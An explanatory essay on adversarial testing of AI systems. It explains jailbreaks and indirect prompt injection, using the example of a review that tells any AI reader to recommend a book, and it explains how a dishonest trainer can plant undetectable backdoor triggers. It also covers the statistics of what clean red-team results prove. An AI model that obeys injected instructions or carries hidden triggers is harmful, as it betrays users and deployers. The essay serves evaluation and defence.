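# Robustness of AI systems under repeated adversarial testing

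## How AI systems are attacked in order to test them

Adversarial testing means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it fails. It is called red teaming when the system's owner has consented. Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to base decisions on them. The results carry weight because people infer from the testers' failed attacks that the system will also withstand real attackers. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the testers did.

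### Models, safeguards and attacks

Most adversarial testing now concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from a very large body of text and then produce new text in response to a user's message. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model from the system, which is one or more models together with the data inputs, software and interfaces around them. Users use the whole system, but testers sometimes have access to only the model, or to an unfinished version of it.

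Suppose a publisher puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about detective novels, and wants it never to reveal the murderer. A safeguard is anything meant to stop the unwanted behaviour. The publisher could train the model to refuse to say who the murderer is, which developers call refusal training, or install a filter that reads each question and reply and blocks any that give the murderer away.

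A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, if a chatbot is supposed to keep the endings of novels secret, a reader who learns a murderer's name by claiming to be the book's proofreader has jailbroken it. If the same claim works for nearly every novel in the chatbot's catalogue, it is a universal jailbreak, a single method that succeeds on most of the forbidden requests in a domain.

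In prompt injection, the attack comes from a third party. For example, a customer might add a sentence to a review telling any AI that reads the page to recommend a certain cookery book. A chatbot asked to summarise the reviews might then follow that instruction instead of just summarising it. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat. They traced the weakness to applications that don't clearly separate data from instructions. The damage can be worse with agents, which companies now also deploy to read email, browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that injected instructions can lead an agent to leak private data or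 run malicious software.

Before testing anything, the publisher needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can interact with, and what resources the attacker has. Here the attacker wants a murderer's name, knows what any visitor to the website knows, can type into the chat window but cannot alter the model, and will give up after twenty messages (the attack budget). An employee who can read the chatbot's hidden instructions belongs in a different threat model, and testing against ordinary visitors reveals little about what the employee could do.

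### A red-team evaluation from start to finish

Testers first choose which harms to look for, then set goals concrete enough to check. If the harm is revealing spoilers, for example, a goal might be to make the system name the murderer in a particular novel. Some exercises deliberately leave this step open. In an early exercise at Anthropic, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) told 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make an AI assistant behave badly. They offered a few example topics but let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

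The testers then choose a threat model, along with the version of the system they will attack. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing a version. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is released. Testing the finished product shows all the protections at work, including the monitoring that catches abusive users, but by then the public also has access to it.

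The next step is to produce probes, each of which is one attacking input or one short attacking conversation. People can write probes by hand, software can generate them, or people can write a first batch and use software to expand it. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), the automated version usually has three parts: an attack model that writes the probes, a target model that receives them, and a judge model that scores the replies.

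A probe that fails once may succeed on the next try, because language models generate text partly at random. Ganguli and colleagues showed each worker two replies at every turn and had the worker pick the more harmful one, which gave each probe two chances to produce a harmful reply.

The judge, which may be a person, a program or a model, decides which probes succeeded. If the publisher's program searches replies for the murderer's name or occupation, and the murderer is the butler, it will count "I can't tell you whether it was the butler" as a spoiler. It will also miss a reply that identifies him indirectly, for example as the man who poured the port. Real judges make similar mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when asked for fake news, produced an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that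 it was false. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases scores this as a successful attack, though a human reader may well see no harm in it.

Wan and colleagues also ran eight automated judges over the same replies from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. On the 520 Llama 3 replies, one judge found that 1.9% of attacks had succeeded, another found 7.7%, and a human annotator found 5.0%. The first judge rated Llama 3 more robust than Llama 2, the second rated it less robust, and the human labels showed hardly any difference. There was only one annotator, so the human figure is only a reference point. When few attacks succeed, most of the successes can be among the replies that judges disagree on. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks, while the remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator had marked.

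The attack success rate is either the share of goals or the share of probes on which the attack succeeds, and the two can differ a good deal. If the publisher's testers send ten probes for each of 50 novels, they send 500 probes in total. If ten of those succeed, spread over five novels, the rate is 2% of probes and 10% of goals.

Test reports usually compare the new result with an older one. For example, OpenAI states in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its jailbreak evaluations for cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on those evaluations, but the percentage alone does not show how strong the jailbreaks were, or how useful the replies to the other 8.5% of requests would have been to an attacker.

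The last step is to repair the system. Ganguli and colleagues used their workers' choices between replies to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used the scores to build safer assistants. Assistants trained by reinforcement learning (adjusting a model so that it earns higher scores) became harder to attack as the models grew larger. Assistants that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they were evasive. Developers also rerun successful attacks on later versions, which is known as regression testing. OpenAI describes this practice for Astra in its *Safety overview* (2026). Repair improves the system but makes the next test harder to interpret, because the system has already been exposed to some of the attacks.

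### From doctored images to language models

Red teaming takes its name from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a table-top game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). American analysts kept the colours for their Cold War simulations, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe the security of classified systems.

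Research on fooling machine-learning systems developed separately, first around spam filters and then around image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that a neural network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, yet the network labelled every one an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples and found them by using optimisation to compute which small changes to the pixels would cause an error. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. When the researchers added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but it classified none correctly after adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large. A system can therefore withstand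 a great deal of random disturbance and still fail at once when someone searches for its weak points, which is the reason for testing with attackers.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a quick way to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. Adding these examples to a network's training lowered its error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Researchers have since used attacks both to find weaknesses in models and to train models to resist them.

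Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that image researchers had a clear measure of success (a wrong label) and a clear limit on the attacker (no pixel may change by more than a set amount), and that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved. Harmful text has no formal definition, and a jailbreaker may type anything. It is also unclear what should count as an attack, since a chatbot reveals nothing when a visitor types the murderer's name and the chatbot repeats it on request.

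*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one language model to write questions for another and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to judge the answers. The method found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a single chatbot. The same year, Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks written by humans. Roughly 80% of these came from about 50 of the workers who took part, so the total overstates how many different people attacked the models.

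### Who tests now

Developers run their own red teams and hire outsiders. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists outside evaluators including SecureBio for biological risks, FAR.AI for jailbreaks, and METR and Apollo Research for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, such as sabotage and deception.

Governments also test AI systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got the model to produce forbidden material in response to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, Digital Watch reports in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Government testers may also see more than an ordinary attacker. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI direct access to the scores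 its filters assign, which let them refine their attacks, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

Anyone can enter the public competitions to attack AI models. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with AI models, according to the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*. In the first contest run by the company Gray Swan, in the autumn of 2024, 631 participants made about 100,000 jailbreak attempts. By early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had logged 8.5 million red-teaming conversations with 147 models over 19 contests. In its November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant.

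A model with a low attack success rate can still be hijacked. In a contest that CAISI analysed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several developers, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

### From "it withstood our attacks" to "it is robust"

Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes this point and adds that people often treat the result as a guarantee when it is only an indicator. Anthropic, for example, released its Fable 5 model on June 9, 2026 with what it considered strong safeguards. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the US government issued an export control directive three days later, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past those safeguards.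 Even an apparent break can be disputed. Kovacs, a journalist at *SecurityWeek*, reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the same model, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

A developer therefore needs further premises to conclude from a clean test that a system is robust. Kaur gives three conditions: enough trials, test inputs that represent those the system will receive in use, and resistance that extends beyond the particular inputs tested. It helps to divide these conditions more finely for attackers, because they choose their inputs and can change them after a failed attempt. The full argument follows, using "robust" for now in the loose sense of able to resist attack.

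The system withstood these probes.

1. There were enough of them.
2. The judge recognised failures.
3. The probes were as strong as the attacks to come.
4. They covered the kinds of attack to come.
5. The system behaves in use as it did in the test, and nobody fitted it to the test.

Therefore the system is robust.

Any of the five can be false while the other four are true. The publisher's testers might send twenty probes and miss a fault that appears once in a thousand conversations. Their judge might pass the reply about the man who poured the port. The staff might attack for an afternoon, while a determined fan would spend a week and learn from every refusal. They might write only in English and miss what the chatbot reveals in Welsh. Or the developers might have trained the chatbot on the test questions, in which case a perfect score shows mainly that it learned them.

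## Three things robustness can mean

"Robust" in that argument's conclusion can mean at least three things, and a system can be robust in one sense but not another. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, compared the measures researchers apply to image classifiers and concluded that the field has never agreed on which of them defines robustness.

Some notation helps to keep the meanings apart. Let F be the set of inputs on which a system fails, as a judge who made no mistakes would decide. (A language model may fail on an input only some of the time, but it is simpler to suppose that each input always fails or never does.)

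A system has *average-case robustness* if it rarely fails on inputs from a stated distribution D, such as the messages that visitors to a website actually send. If ε is the highest failure rate the owner will accept, then:

Pr(x is in F) ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D.

It has *worst-case robustness* if it fails nowhere in a stated set S:

no x in S is in F.

It has *budget-limited robustness* if no attacker with a stated budget B has more than a small chance, δ, of finding a failure:

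Pr(A finds an x in F) ≤ δ, for every attacker A who spends at most B.

The budget consists of attempts, computing and money. The definition also needs the rest of the threat model.

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) expresses all three with one formula for classifiers. An attacker receives a random example, may change it slightly, and wins if the classifier then gets it wrong. The classifier's risk is the highest chance of winning among a chosen class of attackers. If the class contains only an attacker who changes nothing, the risk is the ordinary error rate. If it contains every attacker, regardless of computing power, the risk is the share of examples for which an error exists within the allowed range of changes. If it contains only attackers with limited computing power, the formula gives the budget-limited version.

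### A hundred failures among a hundred million inputs

Suppose the detective-novel chatbot can receive 100 million different questions and reveals the murderer in response to 100 of them. A question picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being one of these. If the publisher will accept one spoiler per 100,000 messages, the chatbot has average-case robustness. It lacks worst-case robustness over the whole set, and would still lack it if only one of the 100 failures remained.

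Suppose a fan works out that the chatbot reveals spoilers only when the questioner claims to be the book's proofreader. All 100 failures are among the 10,000 questions of this kind, so each try now has a 1 in 100 chance of success, 10,000 times the random user's chance. Over the twenty messages in the publisher's threat model, the fan's chance of getting at least one spoiler is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five messages it would be just under 5%, and with 500 it would be over 99%. Whether the chatbot has budget-limited robustness therefore depends on B and δ, and a claim of robustness is not definite unless both are stated. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does the reverse calculation, predicting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate.

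The other two notions depend just as much on what the tester states. The figure of one in a million applies when users are equally likely to ask any of the questions. If one message in a hundred came from someone claiming to be a proofreader, the failure rate would be one in 10,000. If the publisher blocked all 10,000 proofreader questions, the chatbot would have worst-case robustness over the remaining questions.

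Worst-case robustness over S is the strongest of the three, because no input in S causes a failure, whether it comes from a user or an attacker. It is also the hardest to establish by trying inputs. Mu and Lim note that even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ near neighbours, so testers would need a mathematical proof. Budget-limited robustness implies some average-case robustness, because an attacker can imitate an ordinary user. If twenty random messages have at most a 1% chance of producing a failure, a single one fails at most about once in 2,000. That is a much weaker guarantee than one in a million, which testers would have to establish separately with many random probes.

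### A trigger that only its maker can use

The fan succeeded by learning where to look, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a model whose failures people can't trigger even if they know where they are. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that produces a chosen answer whenever the input carries a secret trigger. It could then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

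In a warm-up version, the trigger is a pattern of n yes-or-no conditions on the input. The chance that a given input matches a randomly chosen pattern is 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 2,048 is less than one in 10⁶¹⁶. But anyone who examined the network could work out the pattern and use it, so the full version replaces the pattern with a digital signature. A private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but not make them. The company adds the checking procedure to the finished model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that the message specifies. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

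This construction works for any training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem) can tell the two models apart by sending inputs and reading outputs. Even someone who can read the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot feasibly find an input on which the two models differ. But that person may well notice the checking procedure and so discover that there is a backdoor. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover reuse of a trigger that someone has seen.

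Goldwasser and colleagues used a different construction to hide the backdoor also from someone who can read the weights. They proved that it works for two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. For networks built on random Fourier features (randomly chosen cosine waves), the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Post-quantum cryptography depends on the same family of problems. For networks built from random ReLU units, a common component of neural networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint signal confined to a few of the many dimensions of random data, a problem called sparse PCA. The dishonest trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. These backdoors are easy to copy, however, because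 the trigger is the same change to every input, so one example reveals it. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both impossible to copy and invisible in the weights.

Later work has brought the result closer to the models people use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted triggers in trained, many-layered image classifiers by adding a sparse signal to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing across the datasets tested. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient detector can do much better than guessing. The detector's task here is to tell the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise added, so a buyer with the original weights could see that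 they had changed, but not whether the change included a trigger.

An attacker who can only slip material into the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers learned solely from labelled examples. If training can learn the rule for recognising a trigger, then a defender with full access to the model and the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. Tests on four language models were consistent with the proof. When the secret was a single position in the text, both sides learned the rule, and when it was a long random key, neither did. Planting a signature trigger therefore requires control of the weights or of the randomness in training. The proof covers only recovery of the rule, not whether a defender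 could notice the backdoor, set it off once or remove it.

### Is the planted model robust?

Suppose the bank's model had no exploitable errors before the company added the signature trigger. The backdoored model has the same average-case robustness as before, since valid signatures almost never occur in ordinary applications. But it has no worst-case robustness, because any application can be changed slightly into one that the model gets wrong.

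Whether the backdoored model has budget-limited robustness depends on who is attacking. Someone without the private key has a negligible chance of success, even with a great deal of computing power, while the company, which holds the key, succeeds on its first try. The bank could send a million probes without a success, but it would get the same result from an honestly trained model, so more probes of the same kind would not help it tell the two apart.

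If the backdoor cannot be detected even by inspecting the weights, proving robustness is also difficult. An efficient procedure that approved the honest model and rejected the backdoored one would tell them apart, which the theorem rules out if its assumptions hold. An efficient procedure that never approves a backdoored model of this kind must therefore reject almost all honest models too.

### Should failures that nobody can find count?

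Garg and colleagues give the best reason for ignoring errors that no real attacker can find, which is that cryptographers already ignore comparable weaknesses. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break any method that encrypts long messages with a short key, but people rely on such methods because no real attacker has that much power. Garg and colleagues also construct a classification task in which each genuine input carries a signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Inputs that would fool the classifier exist, but finding one would mean forging a signature. It seems perverse to call this classifier fragile because of errors that no one can find. Their notion of robustness is also practical, because an attacker who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by winning the game.

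On the other side, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that testers who cannot find a model's failures efficiently cannot tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, or know before release whether the model might fail catastrophically. Other people may also be able to find a failure that the testers cannot, or it may become possible to find later. For example, a trigger might consist of the closing prices of a hundred shares on some future date, which no tester could produce today but anyone could look up in a newspaper once they were published.

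The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different failures in mind. In Garg and colleagues' task, an attacker has to forge a signature to reach an error, whereas in the bank's model somebody already has the key. It seems reasonable to discount a failure only if there is good reason to think that no one has a shortcut to it and that events won't provide one. That reason has to come from knowing who trained the model and how, since the probes look the same whether or not someone has a shortcut. The failure must also be hard to reach without one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, contrast cryptographic hardness with a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could overcome in a day, which they would not count as secure in this sense.

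Counting unfindable failures can also lead to action, because an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is possible for some tasks, depending on the pattern of the correct answers. However, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that efficient defence is impossible, even against a randomly chosen trigger, for classes of model rich enough that a model's workings can be hidden.

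### Which notion fits which claim

A claim about accidents in ordinary use depends on average-case robustness, because ordinary users do not go looking for failures. The test inputs should resemble real traffic. The amount of traffic also matters, because a chatbot that fails once in a million messages and handles ten million a day will spoil about ten endings daily.

The budget-limited notion is the right one for public misuse, and the budget should cover everyone who might try. If 1,000 fans each send twenty proofreader questions, together they will get about 200 spoilers. If one fan posts a working question online, everyone else needs only a single message.

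A capable state might have a very large budget, a copy of the weights and perhaps an agent inside the company that trained the model. As an attacker's budget grows, budget-limited robustness approaches worst-case robustness, so the safest standard against a state is worst-case robustness over every input it could send, where anyone can establish it. Otherwise, anyone claiming robustness should state what budget they assume the attacker has and whether they assume that nobody has planted a trigger.

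Reports often claim one kind of robustness based on measurements of another. A low success rate on a list of old attacks is an average over that list, but readers easily take it to mean that attackers will fail. Nasr and colleagues examined two defences against prompt injection that had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks. When they searched for attacks suited to each defence, more than 95% succeeded. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra is likewise an average over a set of evaluations, not the chance that a determined attacker would fail.

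Another mistake is to infer that a model has no failures because one attack found none. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between a model's true risk and the risk that a particular attack measures its *obscurity* to that attack. One image defence classified 75% of images correctly under the attack its developers had used and none under a stronger one, so all of its apparent robustness was obscurity to the first attack.

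Even a proven worst-case claim can mislead if its set S leaves out what real attackers do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copies. Much research had concentrated on changes too small for people to notice, but the pirate's viewers will put up with a cropped picture, so a guarantee that covers only invisible changes would not stop him.

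Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat a single jailbreak as proof that a system is unsafe for ordinary users. The fan's first spoiler shows that the chatbot lacks worst-case robustness, but other visitors still face a one-in-a-million risk. That figure no longer holds once they start copying the fan's question, because the publisher tested a different distribution of messages.

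## What it shows when no attack succeeds

Suppose the publisher's testers pick n questions at random from a fixed source, such as a long list of known jailbreaks, and the chatbot answers every one without a spoiler. Suppose also that the results are independent, meaning that one has no bearing on another. The chatbot's success is then evidence of average-case robustness, but only for questions from that source.

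If the chatbot fails on a share p of the questions in the source, it passes one random probe with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would therefore make a clean sheet very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that gives a clean sheet less than a 5% chance. The largest value left is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

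p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. After 520 clean probes the bound is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174.

The bound is about 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, provided that there were more than 30 patients. At 30 patients the rule gives 10%, compared with 9.5% from the exact formula.

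The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this chatbot's failure rate is below 0.57%, since that also depends on how likely each rate was before the test.

The bound also covers only failures the judge can detect. If the judge detects half of all spoilers, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 1.15%.

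### Passing a system that fails once in 1,000

Suppose the publisher considers one spoiler per 1,000 questions unacceptable. A chatbot that fails at that rate has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing all 520 probes. Passing a system whose true failure rate is too high is called false certification.

To keep the chance of false certification at or below φ for a system with failure rate p, testers need

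n ≥ ln φ / ln(1 − p).

Kaur calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, testers need 299 probes to reduce the chance of seeing no failures to 5%. They need 2,995 probes if the rate is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%, so each tenfold drop in the failure rate takes about ten times as many probes.

A rule that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 questions fails half as often as the one the publisher wants to keep out, but it has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 probes without a failure. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing a few failures and sending more probes. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for a simulated robot that should fail in no more than 5% of its runs. To establish this with 90% confidence, testers need 45 runs if they see no failures, 77 if they see one and 105 if they see two.

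Testers have to decide in advance which of these tests they are running. A tester who plans 45 runs, sees one failure and then adds 32 more gives the robot a second chance to pass. If the robot's true failure rate is 5%, this raises its chance of passing from just under 10% to about 14.5%.

Kaur applied the same kind of arithmetic to eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to test for a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to test for 0.1%. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, which has 313 items.

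Comparing two models takes even more prompts than checking one. If the first model fails 1% of the time and the second 0.5%, the chance that a suite detects the difference ranges from 15% for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest. For an 80% chance, testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model. These results depend only on the suites' sizes and the failure rates Kaur assumed, so they don't rank the suites by quality. The smallest, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts rather than attacks and tests whether a model refuses too much. The largest consists of multiple-choice questions.

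### How far a clean sheet should change an opinion

An upper bound shows which failure rates are hard to reconcile with the result. It doesn't show how strongly the result favours one rate over another. For that, the tester chooses an unacceptable rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, and divides the probability of a clean sheet under the first by its probability under the second. This gives the likelihood ratio:

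Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

Λ is the probability that every attack fails if the system has the unacceptable success rate, divided by the probability that every attack fails if it has the acceptable one. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of the unacceptable rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. A Λ of 1 means the test provided no evidence, and a Λ closer to 0 means stronger evidence for the acceptable rate. If 520 probes all fail, the unacceptable rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, then Λ is 0.77. For someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test, the probability of the unacceptable rate falls from 50% to 44%.

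The result depends a great deal on which rates the tester compares and on what people believed beforehand. These are the figures for 520 clean probes:

| Unacceptable rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the unacceptable rate, if 50% before | Chance of the unacceptable rate, if 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.59 | 37% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 87% |
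| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 90% |

The ratio in the second row is still 59%, because no attack can succeed against a system that never fails. In the last row, the test makes almost no difference.

If the tester wants Λ to be no higher than some threshold τ, rearranging the formula gives the number of clean probes:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)].

For small rates, this is close to ln(1/τ) / (p₁ − p₀), so the number of probes depends on the gap between the two rates. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, halving the odds that the system has the unacceptable rate takes 138 clean probes when that rate is 1% and 1,386 when it is 0.1%.

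Kaur assumes that no one could reasonably send more than 100,000 independent probes. If the unacceptable failure rate is again twice the acceptable one, 100,000 probes without a failure can halve the odds that the system is unacceptable only if the unacceptable rate is at least 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for bigger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

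The limit of one in 72,000 depends on several choices. It is about one in 22,000 for a tester who wants to cut the odds tenfold, and about one in 144,000 for one who compares the unacceptable rate with a perfect system. The ceiling of 100,000 probes is also an assumption, and it will rise if probes get cheaper. It seems reasonable for now, since Gray Swan's 8.5 million logged conversations average about 58,000 per model and were far from independent.

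How small Λ needs to be depends on the stakes. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one needlessly. Releasing the system is the better choice when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/L, so a test in which no attack succeeds has to bring Λ down to 1/L divided by the odds before the test. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and begins with even odds. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, this regulator needs 9,204 probes without a successful attack. A regulator who began with a 10% chance that the system was unsafe would need 4,813. One who began with a 1% chance would need only 21, because the starting odds of 1/99 are already close to the 1/100 required for release.

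The same formula gives the weight of a single successful probe. Suppose one of 520 probes succeeds, and the tester is comparing success rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A success is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it doubles the odds in favor of that rate, while the 519 unsuccessful probes multiply them by 0.77. Together they raise the odds by a factor of 1.54. If no probe had succeeded, the odds would have fallen by a factor of only 1.30, so the single success is stronger evidence here than a clean result would have been.

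When the unacceptable rate is higher, a run with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one. For 520 probes, Kaur puts the point where the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions at an unacceptable rate of 0.13%, with the acceptable rate at half that. Above about 0.27%, even a single failure favors the acceptable rate. A system that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 probes, so one failure suggests that the true rate is lower.

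### Ten versions of the same question

Testers' probes are seldom independent. The publisher's team sent ten probes for each of 50 novels, and a chatbot that has withheld a novel's secret in nine probes will probably withhold it in the tenth. The 500 probes therefore provide less information than 500 independent ones would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

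Here m is the number of probes in each family of related ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, which is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing n by DEFF gives the effective number of probes. With ten probes per novel and ρ at 0.1, DEFF is 1.9, so the 500 probes are equivalent to about 263 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be equivalent to 50, one for each novel. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% if the probes are independent, 1.1% if ρ is 0.1, and 6% if ρ is 1.

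Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formulas for a test with no successful attacks is only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that represents the dependence directly. For any given failure rate, though, positive correlation makes it more likely that no attack succeeds, so testers who ignore it will be too confident.

When every attack fails, the results also contain no information about the correlation ρ, because they are all the same. The testers have to estimate ρ from other models, or from earlier versions on which some attacks succeeded.

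Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model it released in 2023, gives an example. Kaur recounts that the company tested 328 prompts and found four for which the model's output scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But users receive responses, so the rate that matters to them is the share of responses that are harmful. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses.

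Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* reports that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on an internal red-teaming evaluation. This ratio isn't enough to work out either model's failure rate.

Choosing the unit is even harder when an attack has several steps. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that failed all ten tries at each of four steps in a dangerous task. It shows that, with this record, the estimated risk of the agent completing the task can stay below 1% for at least 169 further tries if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. When an attacker revises each message in response to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains.

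### The same problem in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers ran into these limits decades ago because they had to demonstrate such low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure. That would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long to give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

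Fixing faults during testing does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from a real program to model how its failure rate fell as programmers removed faults. According to the model, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. As the program improves, the remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to appear.

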